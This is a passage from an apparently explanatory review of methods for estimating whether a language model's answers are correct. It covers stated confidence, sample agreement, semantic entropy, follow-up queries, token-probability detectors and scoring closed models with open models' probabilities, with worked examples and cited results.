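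So a model's internal vectors do contain information about why it is unsure, but a user of a closed model cannot read them. The hint test needs only next-token probabilities, so it might work with a provider that returns a few of them, though the difference between LLaMA and Pythia makes that hard to count on. The labels are also less reliable for list questions, because both models spread their probability at the start of an entry, and the method would call the uncertainty aleatoric even if some of the small model's candidates were false. Ahdritz and colleagues say that they set aside such mixtures of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and that gaps in the large model's knowledge add errors to the labels.

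### Asking the model how sure it is

The easiest signal to get from text is the model's own statement of confidence. In *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) asked four models to answer factual questions from Natural Questions and add "certain" or "uncertain". One was the version of GPT-3.5 behind ChatGPT in late 2023. It got 42 per cent of the questions right and was certain but wrong on another 42 per cent. It said "uncertain" on only 21 per cent.

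The model's stated confidence matched the truth 52.5 per cent of the time, less often than if it had always answered "uncertain" (57.7 per cent). Splitting answers by their average token log probability matched the truth 67.4 per cent of the time, but this method needed a cut-off. The researchers chose it using labelled questions of the same type, and the best cut-off varied widely between datasets.

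Stated confidence was lower for more obscure facts. When asked to name a celebrity's mother or father, GPT-3.5 answered "uncertain" 23 per cent of the time. When asked to name a child of that parent, which texts mention less often, it answered "uncertain" 56 per cent of the time. So stated confidence may help to identify obscure types of question even if it is a poor guide to single answers. Ni and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared stated confidence with token probability. On Natural Questions, the rank correlation between the two was 0.22 across individual questions but 0.95 across the averages of ten groups. The models tested are now about three years old, and newer ones may state their confidence more accurately.

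### Agreement between samples, and semantic entropy

A user can also ask the same question several times at a temperature above zero and check whether the answers agree. They should nearly always agree if the model has learned the fact well, and vary if it hasn't. SelfCheckGPT, a widely used method of this type, compares an answer with further samples. When Moslonka and colleagues ran it with ten samples on trivia questions, its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.81 across four open models.

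Simple agreement has the same weakness as token probability, because it counts different wordings of one answer as disagreement. Semantic entropy groups the sampled answers by meaning, as Kuhn and colleagues introduced, and measures how spread out the answers are across the groups. A discrete version counts the samples in each group instead of adding up their probabilities, so it needs only the sampled text.

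Suppose a user asks a model ten times which spiny Australian lizard eats almost nothing but ants. The model answers "thorny devil" five times, "thorny dragon" twice, "moloch" once and "frilled lizard" twice. If each wording counts separately, the shares are 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, and the entropy is 1.76 bits. But the first three names refer to the same animal, so grouping the answers by meaning leaves two groups, with shares of 0.8 and 0.2. The semantic entropy is then 0.72 bits, which indicates much less doubt.

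Grouping doesn't help with a request for a list, so the user has to turn each entry into its own question, such as whether the short-beaked echidna lives only in Australia. If seven of ten replies are yes and three are no, the entropy is 0.88 bits, close to the maximum of 1. Only one answer can be right, so the spread here does indicate missing knowledge.

Repeated sampling is a slow way to find answers that the model rarely gives. An answer that turns up in one sample in a hundred has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in a hundred samples. Wen and colleagues tried to get more unusual answers from GPT-4 by raising the temperature, but the model produced scrambled text after a few words.

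### Follow-up questions

In *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) estimate whether a model's answer is right by putting about fifty yes-or-no follow-up questions to the model, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" and "Are your responses free from bias?". GPT-4 wrote forty of the questions. The researchers record the probability of "yes" for each one. A single reply may be weak evidence of whether the answer is right, so they train a linear classifier on answers already marked right or wrong to weight these probabilities and combine them into one score.

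The table shows the AUROC on two reasoning tasks, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and Code Contests (programming problems).

| Signal | GPT-3.5, mathematics | GPT-4o mini, mathematics | GPT-3.5, programming | GPT-4o mini, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question about confidence, after the answer | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Agreement between ten samples | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
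| Semantic entropy | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| About fifty follow-up questions | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

The agreement scores are suspiciously close to chance, probably because two long solutions rarely match exactly even when both are right. The comparison also somewhat favours the follow-up method, which can learn from labelled answers how to combine some fifty numbers, while each other signal is a single number.

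The classifier partly carried over to new questions. Sam and colleagues trained one on Llama 3 70B's answers to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on Natural Questions. It scored 0.90, against 0.83 for agreement and 0.80 for the single question about confidence. When they trained on Natural Questions and tested on SQuAD, the classifier scored 0.79 and the single question 0.78, so the other forty-nine or so follow-up questions added almost nothing.

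The method can also work when the provider returns only text. The researcher asks each follow-up question several times and uses the share of "yes" replies in place of the probability. Sam and colleagues prove that the classifier's weights approach the best ones at a rate of

1/√n + √n/k

where n is the number of labelled answers and k the number of samples per question. The second term shrinks only if k grows faster than the square root of n, so a bigger training set needs more samples for each question. In practice the loss was small. When they simulated sampling from GPT-3.5's returned probabilities on one dataset, the AUROC fell by less than 2 points.

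### Detectors that use a few returned probabilities

Where a provider returns the likeliest few tokens with their probabilities, a single query may be enough. The entropy production rate, which Moslonka and colleagues proposed in 2025, is the average entropy per token, calculated only from the probabilities the provider returns:

EPR = (1/N) × Σ H(j), summed over the answer's N tokens

In the earlier "quokka" example, the entropy at the first token is 1.20 bits. If a single alternative takes all the remaining probability at each of the next two tokens, their entropies are 0.47 and 0.08 bits, and the average over the three tokens is 0.58 bits. Most of it comes from the first token, where the alternatives are the koala and the numbat. Both are correct answers, so on a list question this score also rises when the model knows many correct answers.

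On trivia questions, the entropy production rate had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.81. It beat ten-sample SelfCheckGPT on three of the four open models, narrowly in one case. Moslonka and colleagues also trained a version that gives each rank its own weight and also takes account of the most uncertain token in the answer, since one doubtful token can make an answer wrong. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.86 on the trivia questions but fell to between 0.65 and 0.73 on a different set. Performance levelled off at about eight to ten alternatives per token, fewer than the twenty that OpenAI allowed at the time.

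All the models had between 8 and 24 billion parameters, and their answers were short. Moslonka and colleagues note that the score can also rise when a model is uncertain about phrasing, especially at the start of an answer.

A detector called GURI uses both the probabilities of the tokens a model considered and the identities of those tokens. Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* that a model choosing between "big" and "small" can have exactly the same probabilities as one choosing between "big" and "huge", although only the first choice changes the meaning. GURI takes the ten most likely tokens at each step and represents each one by a fixed string of random numbers that identifies it. A small network combines these numbers with the token's probability, and a larger one reads the whole sequence and estimates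 whether the answer is right.

Across three open models and three sets of questions, GURI had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.72 for LOS-Net, a similar detector that uses only the probabilities. On GPT-4.1, a closed model, GURI averaged 0.72 and LOS-Net 0.67. GURI did better on two of the three sets there, but slightly worse on trivia questions.

GURI may not work for the reason the "big" and "huge" example suggests. Random tags contain no information about which words are similar in meaning, yet they worked better than tags from a trained model, which do. GURI may instead learn which particular tokens tend to appear as alternatives when an answer is wrong. That would fit its poor results on unfamiliar material. When Goldshtein and colleagues trained it on questions with a supporting passage and tested it on questions without one, or the reverse, the average AUROC was 0.53, close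 to guessing. The labels are also rough, because an answer counted as right if it contained the reference text anywhere.

For a list question, the names of the alternatives could in principle supply the missing information. A detector that had access to them might identify the koala, the quokka and the numbat as all correct when the model's probability is split between them. But Goldshtein and colleagues trained and tested GURI on questions with a single reference answer.

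### The cost of checking a whole list

The methods' costs differ far more for a list than for a single answer, because most methods have to process each entry separately. The table is based on a list of fifty entries and, for methods that use sampling, ten samples.

| Signal | Extra queries for one answer | Extra queries for fifty entries | Labelled answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0 | 0, if the model rates each entry as it writes | None |
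| Agreement or semantic entropy | About 10 | About 500 | None |
| Follow-up questions, with probabilities | About 50 | About 2,500 | Yes, to train the classifier |
| Follow-up questions, text only | About 500 | About 25,000 | Yes, to train the classifier |
| Entropy production rate | 0 | 0, if calculated entry by entry | Only for the trained version |
| GURI | 0 | 0, if retrained to judge single entries | Yes, about 8,000 per dataset in the open-model tests |

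Except for stated confidence, the methods that need no extra queries depend on probabilities that the strongest OpenAI and Google models no longer return. Users of those models have to pay for repeated queries, rely on the model's stated confidence, or take the confidence score from an open model.

A user can also sample by requesting the whole list ten times and counting how often each entry appears. This takes ten queries instead of 500, but it brings back the problem of shared probability. If the numbat is in only three of the ten lists, the model may have low confidence that it belongs there, or there may be 300 suitable animals the model could list and room for only fifty. Asking about the numbat directly would show which explanation is right, but a user can do that only for animals that have appeared on at least one list.

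## Scoring a closed model's answers with an open model's probabilities

An open model can score a closed model's answer without another query to the provider. The user runs the open model on the same question and uses a number from it as the score. Researchers have used three different numbers for this, and two of them do not depend on the closed model's answer.

### Three scores for one question

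Suppose a user asks a closed model which egg-laying mammal lives only in Australia. The closed model incorrectly answers "the short-beaked echidna", which also lives in New Guinea. An open model correctly answers "the platypus", giving it a probability of 0.85 and the echidna 0.10.

- The wording score is the open model's probability for the exact words that the closed model wrote. Here it is 0.10, low enough to make the user check the echidna.
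- The own-answer score is the open model's probability for its own answer. Here it is 0.85, so the user would trust the echidna because the open model was sure of the platypus.
- The question score comes from a small classifier, called a probe, that takes the open model's internal vector for the question alone. A researcher trains the probe on questions that the closed model has already answered, each marked right or wrong. If the closed model usually does well on questions about animals, the probe might give 0.80.

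The table shows what happens to each score if the closed model gives the right answer instead.

| Score | Closed model answers "echidna" | Closed model answers "platypus" |
|---|---|---|
| Wording score | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Own-answer score | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Question score | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The own-answer score and the question score estimate how hard the question is. They are useful if the closed model tends to fail on questions that are hard for the open model, or on types of question that a probe can learn to recognise. They can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

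The wording score can catch such an error only if the open model gives the wrong answer a low probability. If the open model also favoured the echidna, the score would be high and the user would miss the error. The score also depends on phrasing. Suppose the closed model adds the Latin name, *Tachyglossus aculeatus*, and the open model gives a probability of 0.02 to any Latin name appearing at that point. The probability of the full wording then falls from 0.10 to about 0.002 at most, although the answer is the same.

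### Scoring the closed model's exact words

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) tested the wording score on biographies. Text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, wrote 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia. Human annotators judged 27 per cent of the 1,908 sentences accurate, 33 per cent partly false and 40 per cent unrelated to the real subject. Text-davinci-003 returned some of its token probabilities, so the researchers could compare them with those that open models assigned to the same text.

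They measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR). A program flags sentences one by one, starting with the most suspicious. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are wrong, and recall is the share of all wrong sentences flagged so far. The area is roughly the average precision across recall levels. Random scores give an AUC-PR equal to the share of wrong sentences, which is 73 per cent here, so a result in the high 70s is poor.

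In the table, "surprise" means the negative log probability of a token, which is high when the token was improbable. The last column gives the correlation between a method's score for a whole passage and the human verdict on it. A positive value means the passages that the method scored as more suspicious tended to contain more errors.

| Model supplying the score | How it scores a sentence | AUC-PR for wrong sentences | Correlation for passages |
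|---|---|---|---|
| None (random) | | 73.0 | |
| Text-davinci-003 | Average surprise | 83.2 | 0.57 |
| Text-davinci-003 | Highest surprise | 87.5 | 0.58 |
| LLaMA 30B | Average surprise | 75.4 | 0.22 |
| LLaMA 30B | Highest surprise | 74.0 | −0.23 |
| LLaMA 30B | Average entropy | 80.8 | 0.34 |
| OPT 30B | Average surprise | 67.7 | −0.32 |

LLaMA 30B did best of the nine open models on average surprise, but it was barely better than random. The six models outside the LLaMA family did worse than random, with correlations from −0.30 to −0.39. For these six, passages with higher average surprise tended to be more accurate.

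Manakul and colleagues suggest that because models write differently, an open model can give even a common word a low probability if the text doesn't match its style. That would explain a weak correlation better than a negative one. The correlation may be negative because accurate biographies contain more specific names, dates and places than invented ones, and a model that hasn't learned these details gives them low probabilities. Within the LLaMA family, the correlation rose with size, from −0.03 at 7 billion parameters to 0.22 at 30 billion, which would fit this explanation if the larger models had learned more of the facts.

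LLaMA's entropy identified wrong sentences better than the probability it gave to GPT-3's words, even though entropy at a given token depends only on the text before it and is the same whichever word GPT-3 wrote next. The part of the probability score that depends on GPT-3's choice of word should have helped separate right words from wrong ones, but it seems to have added mostly noise.

Sampling worked much better than any of these scores. When Manakul and colleagues drew twenty more passages from GPT-3 and had ChatGPT check each sentence against them, the AUC-PR was 93.4 and the correlation 0.78.

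### Concentrating on names, dates and nouns

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection with Stronger Focus*, argue that the fault lay in how earlier work combined the probabilities and not in using a second model. Their score for a token adds its surprise to a measure of how many continuations were open at that point:

h = −log p + 2^H

H is the entropy in bits, so 2^H is the number of equally likely continuations that would give the same entropy. With four equally likely continuations, H is 2 and 2^H is 4.

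A passage on the gymnast Mackenzie Caquatto illustrates the problems. It states twice that she competed at the 2012 Summer Olympics, which is false, and once that she was born in 1992, which is true. The open model gave the first "2012" a low probability but the second a much higher one, because the passage had already made the claim. It also gave "1992" a low probability, because "Caquatto was born in" can be followed by a place as well as a year, and some of the probability went to the first words of West Chester and Coral Springs.

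The method, which later work calls Focus, makes three changes. First, it averages only over keywords (named entities and other nouns), because errors in words such as "the" are rarely factual.

Second, a keyword inherits some suspicion from earlier keywords that the open model attends to when it processes the new one:

new score = h + γ × (weighted average of the earlier keywords' scores)

The weights are the shares of attention, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes the penalty fade as it passes from word to word. Suppose the second "2012" has a score of 1.2, and 80 per cent of its attention goes to the first "2012", which has a score of 6, and 20 per cent to a keyword with a score of 2. The weighted average is 5.2, so with γ at 0.5 the new score is 1.2 + 0.5 × 5.2 = 3.8.

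Third, the method corrects the probabilities themselves. It inserts a label for the type of entity before each name or date, so that the open model compares "1992" with other dates. In the example, the probability of "West" falls to 0.03 and the three most likely words all relate to dates. Language models tend to assign too little probability to rare tokens, so the method also uses counts from a million documents to raise the probability of rare tokens relative to common ones.

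Zhang and colleagues report that Focus with LLaMA 30B reached an AUC-PR of 89.8 and a correlation of 0.77 on the GPT-3 biographies. The earlier test used the same open model and text, so the way it combined probabilities explains much of its failure. With LLaMA 7B, Focus reached an AUC-PR of 84.3, slightly above the 83.2 from GPT-3's own average surprise but below the 87.5 from GPT-3's highest surprise in each sentence, which was the best result from GPT-3's own probabilities. The sampling method with ChatGPT as checker still did better than Focus with either LLaMA model, but at a much higher cost.

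Later tests were less favourable. *HalluEntity* (2025) compared five scores based on token uncertainty, including Focus, on text in which annotators had marked 18,785 entities as true or false. The scores were poor at locating false content and flagged too much true content, which suggests that the token probabilities of the two overlap heavily. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) compared methods across twelve datasets, including translation, summaries and mathematics. Focus averaged 0.392 on the paper's measure, against 0.385 for perplexity, which is average surprise in another form. On trivia questions, Focus did worse than perplexity, with 0.619 against 0.660. Focus's large advantage on biographies doesn't seem to carry over to most other tasks.

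### Using the open model's confidence in its own answer

Shrivastava and colleagues avoided the wording problem by ignoring what GPT-4 wrote. They scored each of its answers with Llama 2 70B's confidence in its own answer to the same question.

The twelve multiple-choice datasets contributed up to 250 questions each. Four were general collections: TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions), CommonsenseQA, OpenbookQA (science) and MedQA (medical licensing exams). The other eight were subjects from MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and ranged from law to abstract algebra.

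Their main measure, the AUC, averages the model's accuracy A(c) over every level of coverage c, the share of questions that it does not skip:

AUC = ∫ A(c) dc, for c from 0 to 1

If four answers, ranked from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right, accuracy is 1 after one answer, 1 after two, 0.67 after three and 0.75 after all four, for an average of 0.85. If the wrong answer had come last, the average would have been 0.94. Even a perfect ordering scores below 1 if any answer is wrong, because full coverage includes every answer. Given GPT-4's accuracy on each of the twelve datasets, a perfect ordering would average about 95 per cent and a random one 73.5.

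Tied confidence scores need special treatment because the way they are handled can change the measured accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues describe a model that gives half its answers a confidence of 1 and gets them all right, and gives the other half 0.5 and gets half of those right. To reach 75 per cent coverage, it has to answer some of the questions scored 0.5 and skip others. If it picks among them at random, its accuracy is about 83 per cent. If it has to treat equal scores alike, it answers everything and its accuracy is 75 per cent. Tie-breaking matters for GPT-4 because its stated confidence took only eight different values across all twelve datasets. The AUC of its stated confidence is 80.5 per cent with random tie-breaking and 78.8 per cent without.

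| Confidence score for GPT-4's answers | AUC, per cent | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's stated confidence | 80.5 | 0.65 | 0.164 |
| Llama 2's confidence in its own answer | 82.1 | 0.66 | 0.242 |
| Stated confidence, with Llama 2 breaking ties | 83.0 | 0.69 | 0.173 |
| Mixture with the best weight | 83.4 | 0.70 | 0.123 |
| Stated confidence combined over five samples | 82.8 | 0.72 | 0.187 |
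| Mixture using the five-sample confidence | 84.6 | 0.74 | 0.164 |

On its own, Llama 2's confidence was only slightly better than GPT-4's stated confidence. Its AUC was higher on nine of the twelve datasets, but its average AUROC was almost the same. An AUROC of 0.66 means that a wrong answer still gets a higher score than a right one about a third of the time. Llama 2's confidence was also less well calibrated, probably because it reflects Llama 2's own chance of being right. Llama 2 answered 59 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 73.5 per cent for GPT-4.

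### Why a weight of one in a thousand is nearly enough

The two scores work better together. The mixture in the table is a weighted average:

mixture = (1 − α) × GPT-4's stated confidence + α × Llama 2's confidence

The best weight for GPT-4 was 0.4. Shrivastava and colleagues appear to have chosen it on the same questions that they report results for, which would make the mixture look slightly better than it is. That concern hardly applies to their other version, which sets α to 0.001. At that weight Llama 2 can't overturn a real difference in GPT-4's stated confidence. It can only put answers with the same stated confidence in order. Three invented questions show the effect:

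| Question | GPT-4 | Llama 2 | Mixture, α = 0.001 | Mixture, α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.89995 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.89950 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.80015 | 0.86 |

GPT-4's scores alone put A and B in a tie, with C last. Setting α to 0.001 breaks the tie, and the order becomes A, B, C. With α at 0.4, Llama 2's low probability for B moves B below C.

The small weight achieved 86 per cent of the best mixture's gain in AUC over stated confidence. GPT-4 stated a confidence of 0.9 on half the questions, which left many ties to break. If half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones scored 0.9, a quarter of all pairs of a right and a wrong answer would be tied at 0.9 alone. Llama 2's probabilities took 1,456 different values across the datasets, so they left few ties.

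Most of the benefit therefore came from compensating for the coarseness of GPT-4's stated confidence, which can also be done without an open model. Asking GPT-4 five times and combining its stated confidences raised the AUROC to 0.72, higher than any mixture that used a single statement. Adding Llama 2 to the five-sample score raised it to 0.74, so the open model still contributed information that GPT-4's own statements did not.

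### Where the own-answer score fails

Llama 2's confidence in its own answer contains no information about which option GPT-4 picked. Given the two models' accuracies, GPT-4 was right and Llama 2 wrong on at least 15 per cent of the questions, so their answers differed at least that often. The cases where GPT-4 was wrong and Llama 2 right matter more, because there the open model could have exposed an error. Shrivastava and colleagues report a correlation of 0.39 between the questions that the two models got right. Combined with the accuracies, this implies that such cases made up roughly 7 per cent of questions, or about a quarter of GPT-4's errors. In these cases, the method gave GPT-4's wrong answer more confidence when Llama 2 assigned a higher probability to the right answer.

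This is easy to fix for multiple-choice questions, because the user can read Llama 2's probability for the letter GPT-4 chose, which avoids the problem of wording. This score would expose those errors, but it would also be lower for every question that GPT-4 answered correctly and Llama 2 got wrong, and there were about three times as many of those questions as errors.

Confidence can transfer badly between models, as it did on TruthfulQA. Llama 2's probabilities ranked its own answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75. The same probabilities ranked GPT-4's answers with an AUROC of about 0.54, close to guessing, while GPT-4's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.67. GPT-4 got 84 per cent of the questions right and Llama 2 only 52 per cent, which means many of the questions that were hard for Llama 2 were easier for GPT-4.

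The average results follow the same pattern. Llama 2's confidence had an AUROC of 0.74 for its own answers, 0.71 for those of GPT-3.5, 0.67 for Claude-v1.3 and 0.66 for GPT-4. The stronger closed models' stated confidence was more reliable, so Llama 2's advantage over it shrank from 0.19 for GPT-3.5 to 0.03 for Claude and 0.01 for GPT-4. These models are all from 2023. Both open and closed models are now far better, but the gap between the two probably matters more than the strength of either.

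### Predicting success from the question alone

The question score uses marked examples of the closed model's successes and failures, so it doesn't have to assume that the same questions are hard for both models. In *A Systematic Assessment of Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this score on six benchmarks with fifteen open models. They treated two stronger models as black boxes and recorded which questions each one answered correctly. For every open model, they trained a lightweight probe to predict whether a stronger model would answer a question correctly, using the open model's vector for that question.

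With Llama 3 8B as the open model, the AUROC reached 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.64 on MMLU. Letting the closed model skip the questions with low scores improved its accuracy on the rest by up to 17.9 per cent. The MMLU result is no better than the 0.66 that Llama 2's untrained confidence achieved for GPT-4, but the two aren't directly comparable because the questions and the closed models differ. The probe was also weaker on benchmarks that need a lot of reasoning, such as SuperGPQA.

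How well an open model worked depended less on its size than on whether the questions the closed model got right and those it got wrong lay in different regions of the open model's vector space, so that a simple probe could separate them. Zhu and colleagues call this representational compatibility. A user would therefore do better to try several small models on a set of marked questions than to pick the largest one available.

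The main limitation is that a probe trained on one dataset transferred poorly to others, so Zhu and colleagues recommend it for questions like those it was trained on. This conclusion is more modest than that of their earlier workshop paper, *Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which stated that smaller models could predict a frontier model's correctness "with high accuracy".

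Probes that predict a model's success from its own vectors seem to transfer better to new datasets. *No Answer Needed* (2025) trained such probes on trivia questions for open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also predicted success on other sets of factual questions, but not on mathematical reasoning. A model's own vectors may contain a general sign of whether it has the fact, whereas another model's vectors can show only what kind of question it is. The link between the kind of question and the closed model's success may change from one dataset to the next.

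### From single answers to free text

Most answers are neither multiple choice nor a single trivia fact. One way to score a paragraph is to split it into facts and have another model answer a question about each. In *Consistency Is the Key*, Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025) use a program to mark names, numbers and similar items in the text, and a small model to write a question that each item answers. A language model then answers the questions without seeing the text, and GPT-4.1 mini judges whether each new answer matches the original.

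In one example, a text states that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006. When asked for the years, the checking model gives 1978, 1986 and 2022, and the mismatch exposes the error. If the answers match, the method also checks the probabilities of the five most likely tokens in the new answer. If these are nearly equal, it still counts the fact as false, because the match could be luck.

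This method combines the open model's confidence in its own answer with a comparison of the two answers, so it covers the case where the own-answer score fails. Gupta and colleagues got an AUC-PR of 0.86 when they used Llama 3.1 8B to check the GPT-3 biographies, compared with 0.73 for random scores and 0.92 for the sampling method. On their question-answering datasets, the same open model wrote and checked the answers, so only the biographies test whether one model can check another.

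An open model can also read an answer alongside a source document. Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, gave small open models a document, a question and another model's answer, and trained classifiers on what happened inside the open models as they read. For GPT-4's answers in RAGTruth, a collection of texts based on supplied documents, the two best open models each had an AUROC of 0.85. Across all the models whose answers are in that collection, seven open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters scored 0.81 to 0.84.

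Here too, model size made little difference. A 3-billion-parameter LLaMA beat the 8-billion one by at most 0.005, though Singh and colleagues emphasize the result. Their method detects answers that depart from a document, which is a different failure from a lack of knowledge. About half of the classifier's signal came from how much the open model attended to the document, so the method would lose its most important input on a question without a document.

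### From single answers to lists

For a list of fifty Australian animals, the own-answer score and the question score each give one number for the whole list. The koala and the echidna get the same number, so neither score can distinguish between answers on the list. At most, the two scores could indicate which list questions are likely to produce bad lists.

The wording score gives each entry its own number, but the ranking would be hard to trust. Correct entries share the probability between them, as they do in the closed model. Earlier entries also affect later ones. After eight Scottish lighthouses in a row, an open model will give a ninth a high probability, much as it did the second "2012". Focus would distort the ranking further, because a false entry could make a correct one below it score as more suspect. The biographies also suggest that rare but correct names get low probabilities.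 The short-beaked echidna is not a marsupial, but it appears in many texts about Australia, so it could easily outscore an obscure marsupial that belongs on the list.

It is better to turn each entry into its own yes-or-no question, as for repeated sampling, and read the open model's probability for "yes". The wording is then fixed, and a high probability for one entry no longer lowers the others. The score also applies to the closed model's claim itself, so if the open model gives "no" a probability of 0.7 when asked about the echidna, the echidna gets 0.3. Fifty entries need fifty short runs of the open model and no further queries to the closed one.

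The tests on multiple-choice questions and biographies give some reason to expect this to work, but neither shows how well it would separate the entries of a single list. Those entries are all plausible answers to the same question, so they can't be separated by differences in difficulty between questions, which the own-answer and question scores rely on. The open model also needs to have learned the facts, but the entries that most need checking tend to be obscure, and a smaller open model may well have learned less about them than the closed model.

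## When one model's doubt is evidence about another's

Scoring GPT-4's answers with Llama 2 works only if the questions that leave Llama 2 unsure also tend to be hard for GPT-4. The argument for expecting this has three premises:

1. Language models learn from much of the same text.
2. If that text rarely states a fact, or gives conflicting versions of it, every model will find the fact hard to learn.
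3. A model that has not learned a fact well spreads its probability over several answers.

When an open model spreads its probability over several answers, a closed model is probably unsure as well, and more likely to be wrong. Shrivastava and colleagues explain their results in a similar way, suggesting that Llama 2 is good at spotting difficult questions, including ones it can't answer. But they couldn't read GPT-4's probabilities, so they could check only whether GPT-4 was wrong, not whether it was unsure.

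### Do the two models fail on the same questions?

The correlation of 0.39 between the questions GPT-4 and Llama 2 got right is for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. For the 13-billion-parameter version, which Wen and colleagues used in their study of GPT-4, Shrivastava and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.19. A correlation of 0 would mean no link, and 1 would mean that both models got exactly the same questions right.

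The table turns these correlations into approximate error rates for GPT-4, using each model's overall accuracy.

| Open model | GPT-4's error rate where the open model is right | GPT-4's error rate where the open model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 12% | 47% |
| Llama 2 13B | 18% | 34% |

GPT-4 is about four times as likely to get a question wrong when Llama 2 70B does, but only about twice as likely when Llama 2 13B does. This gives the second premise some support, and the difference between the two Llama models means the choice of open model is important.

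The link may be weaker within a single subject. Both models did badly on abstract algebra and well on US foreign policy, and such differences between subjects raise the correlation if it is calculated across all twelve datasets together. They don't help someone checking a list of Australian animals, where every entry concerns the same subject.

When Shrivastava and colleagues mixed the weaker 13B model's probabilities with GPT-4's stated confidence, they still got 66 per cent of the AUC gain that the 70B model had given. Much of that gain came from breaking ties, which even a rough score can do.

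### When both models give the same wrong answer

Larger studies have measured how often two models choose the same wrong option. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. Helm had 71 models and 14,042 questions, and Hugging Face's leaderboard had 349 models and 12,032 questions.

On Helm, each question has three wrong options, so two models that err at random would pick the same one a third of the time. When both models in a pair were wrong, they agreed 60 per cent of the time on average. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent for random errors. Some agreement above these random rates is to be expected, though, because exam writers choose tempting wrong options, and even people who had never read the same books would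 often pick the same ones.

Pairs from the same company agreed more often on both leaderboards. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. One pair, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues found the same trend with a stricter measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). It builds on an older formula that subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance:

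similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B were both right or both wrong on roughly 71 per cent of Shrivastava and colleagues' questions. Two unrelated models with the same accuracies would match on 54 per cent, so the similarity is (0.71 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or 0.37. This older formula counts two different wrong answers as agreement. A newer measure, CAPA, counts them as disagreement and also uses the probabilities each model gives the answer options. If one model gives three options 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, their observed agreement on that question is 0.30 + 0.12 + 0.01 = 0.43.

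Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. Models in the more accurate bands were more similar to each other. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, so difficulty explains little of this trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, but its cause is still unknown.

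Neither study looked at training data, so the first premise is still an inference. Models from different companies may make the same mistakes because they were trained on the same text, or because one developer trained its model on another model's output. A user can benefit from the correlation without knowing which explanation is right. But it matters whether the models share wrong answers as well as difficulties, because a user can't detect a falsehood with an open model that has also learned it.

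### Where false alarms and misses come from

The table shows estimated percentages for the four combinations of what GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B know, based on the same correlation and accuracies as before. A right answer counts as knowledge here, although some right answers to multiple-choice questions are lucky guesses.

| | Closed model knows the fact | Closed model does not know the fact |
|---|---|---|
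| Open model knows the fact | The right answer gets a high score (52%) | The open model can expose the wrong answer, if the user scores the closed model's own words (7%) |
| Open model does not know the fact | The right answer gets a low score, which is a false alarm (22%) | The wrong answer gets a low score if the open model is unsure, but a high one if it has learned the same error, which is a miss (19%) |

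False alarms come from the bottom left cell. A larger model may have learned facts that a smaller one has not, as Calderon and colleagues found with Wikipedia. The closed model may also be newer. If zoologists described a lizard last year, a closed model trained this year may correctly list it, while an open model trained two years ago will give the name almost no probability. When the open model is newer, it may catch an entry that was right when the closed model's training ended but is now outdated, such as a listed lizard that zoologists have since found in New Guinea. Private data can also cause false alarms, because a provider that licenses a museum's records can teach its model facts that no open model has seen.

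Most misses come from the bottom right cell, which contains almost three-quarters of GPT-4's errors. If GPT-4 and Llama 2 chose the same wrong option there as often as models did on Helm, they would share a wrong answer on about 12 per cent of all questions. This is an upper estimate of the misses, because Llama 2 might still be unsure of some of those answers. The top right cell also produces misses if the user relies on the own-answer score.

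Kim and colleagues observed both kinds of mistake when they used one model's answers to mark another's. Each marking model overrated less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that it shared, and underrated more accurate models because it rejected their right answers to questions it had got wrong. A user who checks a strong closed model with a weaker open one should therefore expect mainly false alarms, in which the open model rejects a right answer.

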